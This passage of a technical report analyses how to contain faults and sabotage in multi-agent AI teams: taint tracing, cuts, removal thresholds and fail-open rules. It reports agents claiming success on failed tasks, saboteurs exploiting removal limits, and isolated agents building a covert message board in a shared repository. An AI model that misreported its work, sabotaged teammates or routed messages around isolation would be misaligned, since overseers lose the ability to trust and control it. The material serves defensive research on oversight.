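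Replacement agents occasionally repeated an action that the record showed as complete. In two of the 114 runs whose notes clearly stated that a customer's address had been updated, the replacement agent updated it again. Repeating an address update is harmless, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice, so the operator should make sure the payment software rejects duplicates before a replacement agent takes over.

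Summaries can also weaken restrictions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how a handover can turn an order to stop into a caveat. Replacing the planner could weaken the shop's rule against partial refunds in the same way. Agents can also overlook useful advice because of where it is recorded. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), where successive teams optimised a program, three teams in a row ignored a key recommendation because it was in an earlier team's report and not in the shared notes. A later team followed the advice successfully after the system introduced a common summary that every team had to read.

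Replacing an agent can also lower a team's performance if its members have trained together. *TeamTR* (2026) replaced the smallest model in a team of three small models with a much stronger one. The team's score on competition mathematics immediately fell by 18%, then gradually recovered. Training the new model on 500 examples of the team's conversations before it joined largely prevented the drop. Most agent teams use general-purpose models that have not trained together, so the same drop may not occur.

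Losing an agent's memory is sometimes an advantage. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, changed agents' tools without telling them. Experienced agents failed most of their tasks because they repeated calls that had worked before, yet they reported success. Agents new to the task mostly succeeded. If the bank changed its refund system overnight, a new coder might notice sooner than coder A. But when the tools' documentation was incomplete, agents succeeded because of their experience.

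## How much to stop once a bad output has spread

Replacing or restarting coder A does little good if other agents have already used its work. Suppose coder A writes a file that gives refund amounts in cents where the bank expects dollars. Coder B builds a list of payments from the file, and the tester plans a trial refund from it. Removing coder A would still leave the listed payments and the trial refund a hundred times too large. Stopping all five agents would prevent these overpayments, but it would also halt work unrelated to the file.

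### Cutting off the source

G-Safeguard, one of the detectors described earlier, acts only on the source. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *G-Safeguard*, the system scores every agent after each round of discussion and cuts the outgoing links of those it flags. If E is the set of links planned for the next round and F is the set of flagged agents, the team continues with

E \ {(i, j) : i ∈ F}.

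A flagged agent can still receive messages and use its tools, but the others no longer hear from it.

Pruning with G-Safeguard can stop an error from spreading without undoing it. In chains of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, 29% of the agents answered common-sense questions wrongly before any discussion. After three rounds, 46% did so without G-Safeguard and 27.5% with it. In teams of 65 agents, pruning cut the share from 51% to 12%. But when attackers manipulated the tools of agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of misbehaving agents was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four team structures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the system identifies an attacker.

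In an independent test, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt G-Safeguard for a film recommender in which some agents represent users and others represent films (*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*). It reduced contamination among the user agents in every setting, but did almost nothing for the film agents when agents had few contacts. They did not measure whether the pruning made the recommendations worse.

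Dealing with the source alone is more likely to be enough if the error starts at the edge of the team. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in two systems with a central coordinator. The infection rate was 100% in both systems when the coordinator received the claim first, but 10% and 16% when a worker did.

The problem is more serious when agents control real devices or payments. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a smart-home service in which a planner gave an assistant a faulty schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. With no response, the assistant issued 13 wrong lamp commands after the alert. Blocking the planner's output then prevented none of them, and cutting the planner's links, as G-Safeguard does, still let 11 through. Blocking every device prevented all 13, but it also blocked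 all ten commands from a separate agent that had never seen the schedule.

### Tracing who read the bad output

Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, looks for a response between these extremes. It works as follows:

1. Agents hold no passwords for outside systems. They send every message and action through a program on their machine, which logs what each task received and produced.
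2. A central controller joins the logs into a graph, with links running from each output to the tasks that read it.
3. When an alert names a bad output, the controller follows the links forward. It marks a task as tainted if the task read the bad output, or read something from a task that was already tainted.
4. By default, the controller applies *full quarantine*. It pauses every tainted task, blocks its actions and holds its outputs.
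5. Alternatively, it applies an *optimised cut*, which blocks only enough to keep tainted work away from systems that the operator has marked as protected, such as the bank.

In the refund team, full quarantine would pause the work that coder B and the tester had based on the file. The optimised cut could let them carry on with anything that didn't lead to a payment.

To find the cut, the controller draws a second graph, G, of the work now in progress and what each task could do next. Let s stand for the tainted work and t for the protected systems. The controller has a set A of possible blocks, such as pausing a task or withdrawing a permission. Each block a removes a set of links R(a) and has a cost c(a), which estimates how much sound work it would stop. The problem is to choose a set of blocks C from A that minimises

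Σ c(a), summed over every a in C,

provided that no path from s to t remains once the links in R(a) are gone for every a in C.

Take a graph with five nodes: coder A's file, coder B, the tester, a payment program and the bank. Coder B and the tester have already read the file, so it is too late to cut those two links. Four others remain, and each block removes one of them:

| Link | Sound work lost by blocking it (minutes) |
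|---|---|
| Coder B to payment program | 4 |
| Tester to payment program | 3 |
| Payment program to bank | 5 |
| Tester to bank | 2 |

The controller has to block the tester's direct link to the bank, which loses 2 minutes of sound work, because nothing else closes that route. It can close the other two routes by blocking either the payment program's link to the bank, which loses 5 minutes, or both links into the payment program, which loses 7. The smallest total loss is therefore 2 + 5 = 7 minutes. If coder B and the tester had 20 minutes of other sound work between them, pausing both would lose those 20 minutes.

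Finding the least disruptive set of blocks is easy when each block affects a single agent or destination and the blocks nest inside one another, as when pausing a task also stops all its payments. Airlock's solver then takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. When blocks overlap in more complicated ways, for example because several agents share a password, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

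### Blocks that arrive too late

A block is useless if the payment has already gone through. Airlock therefore counts a block a as removing a link e only if

t_now + β + L(a) < d(e),

where t_now is the current time, β allows for planning, L(a) is the time the block needs to take effect, and d(e) is the earliest moment at which something could pass along the link. The default settings are 0.05 seconds for β and 0.4 seconds for L(a).

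If the payment program could pay the bank in three seconds but its machine took four seconds to apply a block, the 7-minute cut would fail. If the other three blocks could take effect in time, the controller would have to use them all, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 minutes.

Commands can take longer than estimated. In the main tests, those to the busiest machine occasionally took 2.3 seconds instead of the planned 0.4. If time is short, the optimised cut therefore starts by holding more than should be necessary. It releases the unnecessary holds only after every machine has confirmed its blocks and the controller has caught up with the logs. This usually took about 0.2 seconds, and no tainted action reached a protected system afterwards in any of the 279 runs that got that far. Zhan and colleagues also prove that none can, provided that the alert names the true source and the logs are complete.

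Taking deadlines into account made only a small difference in the experiments. With an artificial delay of four seconds, a version of the cut that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs, while the full version let none through.

Slow records were a far bigger problem. In tests on a workflow of 63 agents, the central controller fell behind, and the typical delay before it received a log entry ranged from about 27 to 91 seconds. It usually made its first decision within half a second of the alert, without complete information about what had spread. Harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. The controller did recognise that it lacked information, and it never reported that it had contained the fault.

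A stop command may not stop work that is already under way, either. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the controls in seven agent frameworks and protocols and found that most rely on the running program to cooperate. None of the seven tracks which agents have used a faulty output.

### Harm stopped and work kept

The main experiments compared Airlock with the controls in two widely used products, Google's A2A protocol and the LangGraph framework. Seven agents on three sites did the same tasks with the same planted faults. A run counted as clean if no action based on the bad output reached a protected system after the alert. Kept work was the share of sound tasks at risk that finished without being redone, weighted by the computation each task needed.

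| Response | Clean runs | Kept work (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

An operator has to look at both columns, because kept work means little on its own. Blocking the faulty output prevented nothing, yet it kept all the sound work. Even the overloaded runs with 63 agents kept 89–98% of the sound work on average.

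Returning to a checkpoint eventually finished all the sound tasks in the typical run, but only by repeating most of them. In total, LangGraph reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions on outside systems.

The medians make the gap between Airlock's two modes look more certain than it is. Across 36 matched pairs of runs, the optimised cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second comparison tested more strategies on Airlock's own software, so the strategies differed only in what they stopped. Its last column covers ten runs with heavy spread, in which tasks that had read bad data also created new tasks and took undeclared actions that their permissions allowed.

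| What the strategy stops | Clean runs (of 54) | Kept work | Kept work, heavy spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's output | 3 | 100% | No clean runs |
| The source's links (G-Safeguard) | 12 | 100% | Not tested |
| The source's whole team | 15 | 99% | 54% |
| All protected actions | 54 | 65% | Not tested |
| All tasks planned to follow the source | 54 | 38% | 25% |
| Tainted outputs and actions only | 54 | 94% | Not tested |
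| All tainted tasks (full quarantine) | 54 | 83% | 54% |
| The cheapest set of links (optimised cut) | 54 | 100% | 100% |

Tracing the bad output seems to matter more than optimising the cut. Holding tainted outputs and actions, without pausing any agents or solving an optimisation problem, was clean in every run and kept 94% of the work. The researchers had predicted that the optimised cut would be better at containing faults when agents misbehaved, but both methods contained every fault.

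The cut had a large advantage only under heavy spread, where it kept 100% of the work and full quarantine kept 54% across ten real runs of the same workflow. In 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with spreading faults, the cut was clean 0.9 percentage points more often but kept 0.8 points less work. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gain in the real runs to the cut's finer controls as a whole, not to the optimisation alone. Full quarantine also needs fewer than half as many control messages as the cut, so it looks like a sensible default unless a fault is spreading fast.

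The agents in both comparisons were programs following fixed plans. A separate test used language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, to prepare meeting rooms from a shared calendar that contained a false booking. The model that read the booking accepted it in every run. Without containment, Gemma 4 and the commercial models together carried out 75 wrong actions in 20 runs after the alert. Both Airlock modes prevented all such actions. When the false booking reached the root planner, full quarantine left all six users' questions unanswered, while the optimised cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly.

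The result depends on what the operator protects. In the smart-home service with the faulty schedule, the researchers protected the lamps but not the assistant's replies to users. After the late alert, the optimised cut prevented every wrong lamp command but let through about 33 replies per run that relied on the bad schedule, while full quarantine let none through. If the refund team's operator protected payments but forgot emails to customers, the team could keep sending emails that state the wrong amounts after the cut.

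### What the alerts and records miss

Every alert in the two comparisons was correct and named the original fault. Real detectors often identify the wrong agent, and a false alert would make Airlock delay sound work. Full quarantine could then be disruptive, because all the work it paused would be worth keeping.

An alert may also point to a symptom instead of its cause. In 36 further runs, the alert flagged only an affected output further along, and the controller started from its best guess at the source. It ranked the true source second every time, but 27 of the runs were still clean. The other nine were all in the workflow where a faulty plan had reached every agent, and they failed because the controller missed other branches fed by the same plan. Starting from several likely sources would probably catch more harm but stop more sound work.

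Long delays before anyone notices a fault make this harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyzes 95 failed runs, using a language model to trace each failure to its origin. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, intervening at the sixth step instead of the second also raised the average number of polluted rounds from 1.0 to 3.9. Airlock's main tests used alerts that came within seconds. A fault that stays hidden for hours could spread much further before tracing begins.

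The record has to cover every channel agents use to communicate. Zhan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents meant to be isolated used a shared software repository as a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days new agents had built another board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A recorder that didn't cover the repository would have missed this traffic. Airlock is designed for faults that don't adapt to it, and its safety proof doesn't cover agents that attack the recorder or the controls.

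Even a complete record shows only what an agent was exposed to, which may not have influenced it. If coder B opened coder A's file just to check its date, Airlock would mark coder B's task as tainted unless the task declared which inputs it had used. In a trial with three commercial coding tools, the system marked 11 of 22 entries on a shared board because of three uses of an outdated text. It also kept the incident open while agents read the text to repair it, so a person would need some way to declare the repaired version safe.

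*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, lists tracing influence through summaries and paraphrases as an unsolved problem. Agents could instead pass on the source of each claim with the claim. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes five checks on whether that information survives each handover, including whether the agent reports the same source and level of support that it received. Passing on sources would give a more precise trail than a list of files opened, but it relies on the agents to copy the information correctly.

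### Limiting spread without an alert

An operator can limit the damage before anything goes wrong by giving each agent less authority. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent that delegates a task can pass on only permissions it already has, along with a limit on how much harm the subtask could do. Every action uses up part of that limit, and delegating a task never increases the possible damage. If the tester could refund at most $50 in total, the mistake with the cents could cost the shop no more than $50 through the tester, even if nobody noticed it. Airlock narrows permissions in a similar way, but in both systems, permissions can't stop a harmful action that they allow.

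Another option is to check messages before other agents read them. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has confirmed. It passes on those that agree and sends back those that conflict. Depending on the setting, it either labels the rest as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base. Airlock's comparison included a strategy based on this filter. The strategy blocked the source's output and was clean in only three of 54 runs. But it acted only after an alert, while the original filter screens every message from the start, so the result is weak evidence of how the original would perform.

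In its developers' own tests, the filter's fastest setting kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs and produced a usable, uninfected result in 88%. AGrail, a rival that screens whole messages, kept the claim out in 79% of runs but produced a usable result in only 11%, which supports measuring harm and preserved work separately. Detection alone barely helped. When the filter could not block messages, it kept the claim out in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% for no defence. The strictest setting raised the share of usable results to 93%, but needed 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result as the fastest one. The filter would also work poorly on facts that nobody has written down in advance, such as the bank's limit on refunds.

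Once the harm has stopped, the affected agents still need correct information. Restoring an earlier state often doesn't fix the problem. The study of 95 failed runs found that returning the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in only 35. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Giving agents the original task may work better. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted an error in the first stage of a four-stage chain that solved mathematics problems. In a chain running on Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell to 37% of its error-free level when each stage received only the previous stage's message. Giving the second stage the original problem raised this to 76%, and giving it to the later stages brought no further gain. Passing on the full conversation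 was less reliable because it also passed on the error.

They also tried replacing the faulty message with a neutral line while letting the later stages see the original problem. Accuracy rose by 21 and 12.5 percentage points with two of the four models and didn't clearly change with the other two. Blocking a bad output and then returning to the original request therefore seems to work well, at least when the request contains what the agents need. Coder B could probably work out from the bank's documentation that amounts should be in dollars, but not what the refund limit was, because that was undocumented.

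## When removal is worth its cost

After containing the damage, an operator still has to decide whether to keep the suspected agent on the team. The decision depends on how likely the agent is to be faulty and how much the team would gain or lose by removing it.

### The basic rule

Let q be the probability that the suspect is faulty. Suppose that removing it raises the team's score by G if it is faulty and lowers the score by L if it is sound. On average, removal changes the score by

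qG − (1 − q)L,

which is positive when

q > L / (L + G).

If the gain from a correct removal (G) equals the loss from a wrongful one (L), the operator should remove any suspect that is more likely than not to be faulty. If L is three times G, the probability that the suspect is faulty should be above 75%.

If every other member is sound, L is the loss defined earlier and G is the harm minus the loss. L + G then equals the harm, so the threshold is the loss divided by the harm. In the refund team, a faulty coder A reduced the number of passed tests by 20 and its absence reduced it by 10, so the threshold is 50%. In the version where its absence reduced the number by 30, the threshold is above 100%, and no amount of evidence would justify leaving its position empty.

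How sure an operator needs to be before removing an agent depends on the type of fault. In *Who's the Mole?*, a saboteur that argued for inferior solutions lowered the decentralised team's programming score by 10 points, while one that invented facts lowered it by 29. If losing a member lowered that score by 5 points, an operator would need to be 50% sure before removing an agent suspected of arguing for inferior solutions, but only 17% sure before removing one suspected of inventing facts.

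### Five voters and one suspect

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each sound agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and a faulty agent is always wrong. A coin toss breaks ties. The percentages below are this report's own illustrative calculations, not measurements of real agents.

| Team | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Five sound agents | 94.2% |
| Four sound agents and a faulty one | 81.9% |
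| Four sound agents | 89.6% |
| Three sound agents and a faulty one | 70.4% |

If one of the five agents is faulty, for example, the team is right only if at least three of the four sound agents are right. The probability of that is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or 81.9%.

Suppose first that a monitor flags one agent and the operator knows the other four are sound. If the suspect is faulty, removing it raises accuracy from 81.9% to 89.6%, a gain of 7.7 points. If it is sound, removing it lowers accuracy from 94.2% to 89.6%, a loss of 4.6 points. Removal therefore raises expected accuracy only when the probability that the suspect is faulty is above 37.5%.

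Suppose the operator knows that exactly one of the five agents is faulty but not which one. Removing the faulty agent still gains 7.7 points. But removing a sound agent leaves the faulty one among the remaining four, and accuracy falls 11.5 points, from 81.9% to 70.4%. The probability of a fault needed to justify removing a suspect therefore rises to 60%.

The difference comes entirely from the team left after a wrongful removal. A team of five sound agents can lose a vote with fairly little loss of accuracy, but a team with a faulty member needs its sound votes to outvote that member. An operator who is certain that some agent is faulty therefore needs stronger evidence against a particular agent before removing it. This is awkward because people want an agent removed after a serious failure. With no evidence about which agent is faulty, each has a 20% chance of being the faulty one, and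 removing one at random would lower accuracy to 74.2% on average.

If the evidence points equally to two agents, each has a 50% chance of being faulty. Removing one of them would lower average accuracy from 81.9% to 80.0%. Removing both would raise it to 89.6%, because three sound voters do exactly as well as four when a coin toss breaks ties. Player elimination uses the same reasoning, which works here only because losing the second agent's vote doesn't lower accuracy.

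Current attribution methods would narrowly exceed the 60% threshold. If an operator relied on a diagnosis that was right 71% of the time, as Claude Opus 5's was on Who&When, removing the blamed agent would raise the team's accuracy by about 2.2 points on average. If one failure in four had a cause outside the team, the gain would shrink to about half a point. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that an agent responsible for one failure will be wrong every time afterward.

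A confused agent is often not worth removing. If the faulty agent guesses at random, the team is right 89.6% of the time with or without it, because its vote has the same effect as the coin toss that breaks ties among the other four. If a faulty agent is right 30% of the time and the other four are sound, removing a suspected agent improves the team's accuracy only when the probability that it is faulty is above 60%. That threshold is 37.5% if a faulty agent is always wrong.

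The example also assumes that the sound agents make independent mistakes. If they all ran on one model and always voted alike, every team in the table would be right 80% of the time, and removing the suspect would not affect the vote.

### Specialists and dangerous agents

The suspect may also do a job that no other agent can do. Suppose this job is worth 5 points to the team, and the suspect does it properly even if it sabotages the vote. Removing the suspect then loses the team those 5 points whether or not the suspect is faulty. If the other four agents are known to be sound, the gain from removing a faulty suspect falls to 2.7 points and the loss from removing a sound one rises to 9.6, so the threshold for removal is 78%. If the job were worth more than 7.7 points, removal would never benefit the team.

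If a faulty suspect's work on the job would be worthless, removing the suspect would lose the team those 5 points only when the suspect was sound, and the threshold would be 56%. Before removing a specialist, the operator should therefore check its other work separately from the behaviour that aroused suspicion.

Replacing the removed agent changes the calculation more than any of this. If the new voter is as good as a sound member and the handover loses the equivalent of 1 point, the threshold is only 8%. The threshold is the same whether or not another member is faulty, because wrongly replacing a sound member leaves the number of sound voters unchanged. Few handovers from an agent like coder A are likely to lose as little as 1 point.

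A faulty agent can also do far more harm than giving a wrong answer. Suppose it has a 1% chance, on each question, of making a payment that does as much damage as 100 wrong answers. That averages out to the harm of one extra wrong answer per question, so the gain from removing the agent rises by 100 points. The threshold falls from 37.5% to 4.1% if the other four agents are known to be sound, and from 60% to 9.7% if exactly one member is faulty.

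Each of the five agents already has a 20% chance of being the faulty one in that situation, so the rule would justify removing any of them. Applying it repeatedly could dissolve the team. It is more sensible to revoke all five agents' permission to make payments, which prevents the large harm and keeps every vote. Where that isn't possible, the operator has to accept that most removals will be mistakes. At a threshold of 4.1%, the operator could remove as many as 23 sound agents for every faulty one, so removal would need to be easy to reverse.

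### Waiting for more evidence

The operator can also wait. Waiting provides more evidence, but a faulty agent goes on doing harm in the meantime. Suppose that the team has 100 questions left to answer, that only the suspect could be faulty, and that the chance of this is 50%. An investigation lasting ten questions would settle the matter for certain. The expected number of wrong answers is then as follows:

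| Response | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Keep the suspect for good | 11.9 |
| Remove it for good now | 10.4 |
| Keep it during the investigation, then decide | 8.5 |
| Suspend it during the investigation, then decide | 8.3 |

The basic rule favours removal here, since 50% is above the threshold of 37.5%, but investigating is better than permanently keeping or removing the suspect. Keeping the suspect in place during the investigation is better than immediate permanent removal as long as the investigation takes no more than 60 questions.

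If the suspect could also make the damaging payments, that limit would fall to about four questions. Suspending the suspect would still lead to only 8.3 wrong answers, because a suspended agent can't pay anyone. Temporary suspension therefore looks like the best first response to a dangerous suspect, as long as the agent can return with its memory intact. But a suspended agent produces no new work to judge, so investigators have to rely on old records or test questions, and a saboteur may answer test questions honestly.

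### A threshold for restarting servers

In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, Hammar and Stadler (2024) worked out when to act on a suspicion that changes over time. They studied a service that runs a copy, or replica, on each of several machines. Each replica is healthy, compromised or crashed. An attacker may compromise a replica at any time, and a controller on the same machine can't observe the compromise directly.

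The controller repeats the same steps every minute:

1. It counts the alerts from an intrusion detector, giving more weight to serious ones.
2. It updates b, its estimate of the probability that the replica is compromised.
3. It either waits or recovers the replica, by starting a fresh copy and loading the service's data from the other replicas.

Suppose b, the estimated probability that a replica is compromised, is 10%, and an alert arrives that is five times as likely from a compromised replica as from a healthy one. b rises to 36%. If a healthy replica has a 10% chance of becoming compromised in the next minute and a second such alert follows, b rises to about 78%. With a threshold of 50%, the controller would wait after the first alert and act after the second.

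To find the best threshold, Hammar and Stadler set the cost of a recovery at 1 and the cost of leaving a compromised replica in place at η per minute. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best policy is to recover the replica once b reaches

(1 − W) / η.

W is the expected extra cost in later minutes if the controller waits now. If W were zero, the threshold would be L/(L + G). A needless recovery loses L = 1 and a justified one gains G = η − 1, so this equals 1/η, as in the basic rule. With η at 2, the value used in the tests, the threshold would be 50%. If W were 0.4, it would fall to 30%.

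W depends on b, so the formula doesn't give the threshold directly, and the general problem is very hard to solve exactly. Knowing that the answer is a threshold makes the problem much easier, because a computer only has to search for the best value. Several search methods came close to the best result within an hour.

Some systems also restart every replica on a fixed schedule. The threshold then rises as the next restart approaches, because the restart will soon remove any attacker anyway. The refund team's operator could apply the same reasoning to a suspect agent whose task ends in five minutes, as long as the agent can't do anything irreversible before then.

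Hammar and Stadler tested their system, called TOLERANCE, on a cluster of 13 servers against ten types of intrusion. The service counted as available while the number of compromised or crashed replicas stayed within what the group could tolerate. These are the results for a service that started with three replicas:

| Recovery policy | Time available | Average minutes until recovery | Share of minutes with a recovery |
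|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (TOLERANCE) | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
| Never | 8% | 1,000 | 0% |

Any recovery policy was far better than none. TOLERANCE's threshold had a small advantage over a 15-minute schedule, which shrank to one percentage point with nine replicas. Part of the advantage came from restarting more often. But compared with a five-minute schedule, TOLERANCE restarted replicas less often and still responded sooner, so the alerts helped it restart them at the right times.

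The test conditions favoured a system that reacts to alerts. Under the listed settings, each replica had a 10% chance of being compromised per minute, so a large share of alerts would have been genuine. The researchers also fitted the detection model to 25,000 samples from the same set-up. They acknowledge that the system's performance depends on the detector's accuracy and that an attacker could cause needless recoveries by triggering false alerts.

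*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which studies the same system, notes that earlier systems restarted members on a schedule or by rules of thumb. Operators of agent teams would probably have to do much the same, since few would have enough past incidents to calculate b reliably.

Recovery is also much less disruptive for a replica than for an agent. A restarted replica gets its data from the others, whereas no other agent in the refund team has coder A's knowledge of the bank. If restarting coder A cost 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold with no later costs would be 75% instead of 50%. TOLERANCE permanently evicts only replicas that have stopped reporting, not compromised ones, and a second controller adds new replicas when too few healthy ones are likely to remain.

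### Limits on automatic removal

A threshold applies to each suspect separately, so a program that follows it may remove most of the group if something makes many members look faulty at once. Companies that run large websites have therefore limited how much their software can remove.

Envoy is a program that distributes incoming requests among a group of servers and temporarily ejects those that seem faulty. By default, it ejects a server after five errors in a row. Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* lists several limits on this, each of which prevents a different failure:

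- Envoy ejects at most 10% of the servers by default. This prevents a bad test or a shared fault from emptying the group.
- A server's first ejection lasts 30 seconds, and repeated ejections last longer, up to 300 seconds. A server with a passing problem returns quickly, while one that keeps failing has fewer chances to spoil requests. Envoy shortens the ejections again once the server is healthy.
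- Before comparing servers' success rates, Envoy requires at least five servers with 100 requests each in the period it examines, which is ten seconds by default. This prevents it from ejecting a server over a few unlucky requests.

These numbers don't suit a small team of agents. A tenth of a five-agent team is half an agent, so the limit would have to be a fixed number of agents. If at most one member of the refund team is faulty, one automatic removal would be a reasonable limit, because the team has one more member than the Byzantine bound requires. An agent also rarely completes 100 comparable tasks in a day, let alone in ten seconds. Comparing the success rates of a planner and a tester makes little sense, because they do different jobs.

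Envoy can also keep a server in the group but send it less work if the server reports that it is performing poorly. An honest agent that lacks information could report that too, but a saboteur would have no reason to report itself.

Envoy's *Panic threshold* describes another limit. If more than half the servers are unavailable for any reason, the program by default ignores their health and sends requests to all of them, which prevents a chain of failures. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and 450 arrive. If six fail their health checks, the other four would have to take about 113 each. They would be overloaded and fail too, until none were left. Spread over all ten servers, the load is only 45 each.

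Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* points out that the servers that failed may also be healthy but too busy to answer in time. Giving them a smaller share of the work may be enough for them to recover.

### Failing open

When its checks leave too few members, a system fails open if it lets everything through and fails closed if it lets nothing through. Amazon Web Services (AWS) load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, fail open. According to AWS's *Health checks for your target groups*, they normally use only healthy servers but send requests to every server if all of them fail their checks.

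Operators can make this happen earlier. In an example from AWS's *Using load balancer target group health thresholds to improve availability*, at least five servers in a group of ten must be healthy. When six fail, the load balancer goes back to using all ten to avoid overloading the four that remain.

The most common reason for such a rule is a shared fault. Haken's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* describes servers whose health check queries a database. If the database fails briefly, every server fails its check at once, though none of them is faulty. The load balancer fails open, so it keeps using them. But a separate program that replaces unhealthy servers may start shutting them all down, and replacing them could take much longer than the database needs to recover.

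Haken advises against letting checks of this kind trigger replacement. He also recommends limiting the speed of removal, for example by letting a program shut down at most one server a minute and alerting a person if it tries to do more. In *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*, Cui summarises similar advice from the Amazon engineer David Yanacek to stop using a single bad server but keep using them all if the whole group appears to have problems.

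An outage in October 2025 showed what can happen without a tight enough limit on removals. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a health-check system that began using new machines before their network connections were ready. Healthy parts of the load balancers then failed their checks, so the system repeatedly removed them from service and restored them. This extra work slowed the system down, and automatic safeguards began to take whole sites out of service, leaving some customers' applications without enough capacity.

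Engineers restored that capacity by switching off the automatic removal, nearly three hours after their monitoring detected the problem. In another part of AWS, failed checks caused programs to shut down servers while it was still difficult to launch new ones. A plan to remove and replace suspects can therefore fail if the same fault affects both the checks and the supply of replacements. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a situation.

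One reason failing open works well against overload is that when a monitor flags many agents at once, a single shared cause is more likely than many separate ones. Suppose each of five agents has a 5% chance of being faulty, and the monitor flags 75% of faulty agents and 5% of sound ones. If these events are all independent, the monitor would flag four or more agents in only about one check in 4,000. A database outage that made every agent look faulty in one check in 100 would be about 40 times as likely an explanation.

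The other reason is that a faulty server left in the group usually does little harm. It returns an error or no answer, and the user can try again. Removing a sound server puts more work on the others and can make them fail. In the basic rule, G is small and L grows with every removal, so the threshold rises as the group shrinks.

Sabotage weakens both reasons. The shared cause may be an attack that has compromised every agent on the same model, in which case all the accusations may be correct. A wrongly trusted agent can also send money to the wrong account, and a retry won't recover it. G may then be so large that even a small chance of sabotage justifies stopping the agent.

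An attacker who knows about the rule can also exploit it. If the team readmits everyone once half its members are under suspicion, a saboteur facing removal only has to cast suspicion on enough colleagues. If the team limits the number of removals, a saboteur can use up the limit by getting a sound agent removed first. Short suspensions let a saboteur act again after each one. With Envoy's default times, the first ten suspensions in a row would last 27.5 minutes in total.

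Cui reports that Amazon's engineers are wary of failing open even for ordinary faults, because they can't fully predict or test the resulting behaviour. Envoy can be set to do the opposite and send requests to no servers once too few are available. This setting suits services that tend to work completely or not at all, and it is closer to what an operator would want if the danger were sabotage.

An agent team doesn't have to use the same rule for every task. If the refund team's monitor suddenly flags four of the five agents, the agents could keep drafting code and reading documents, since a person can check that work later. But the payment software should refuse every request until someone finds out whether the fault is in the agents or the monitor.
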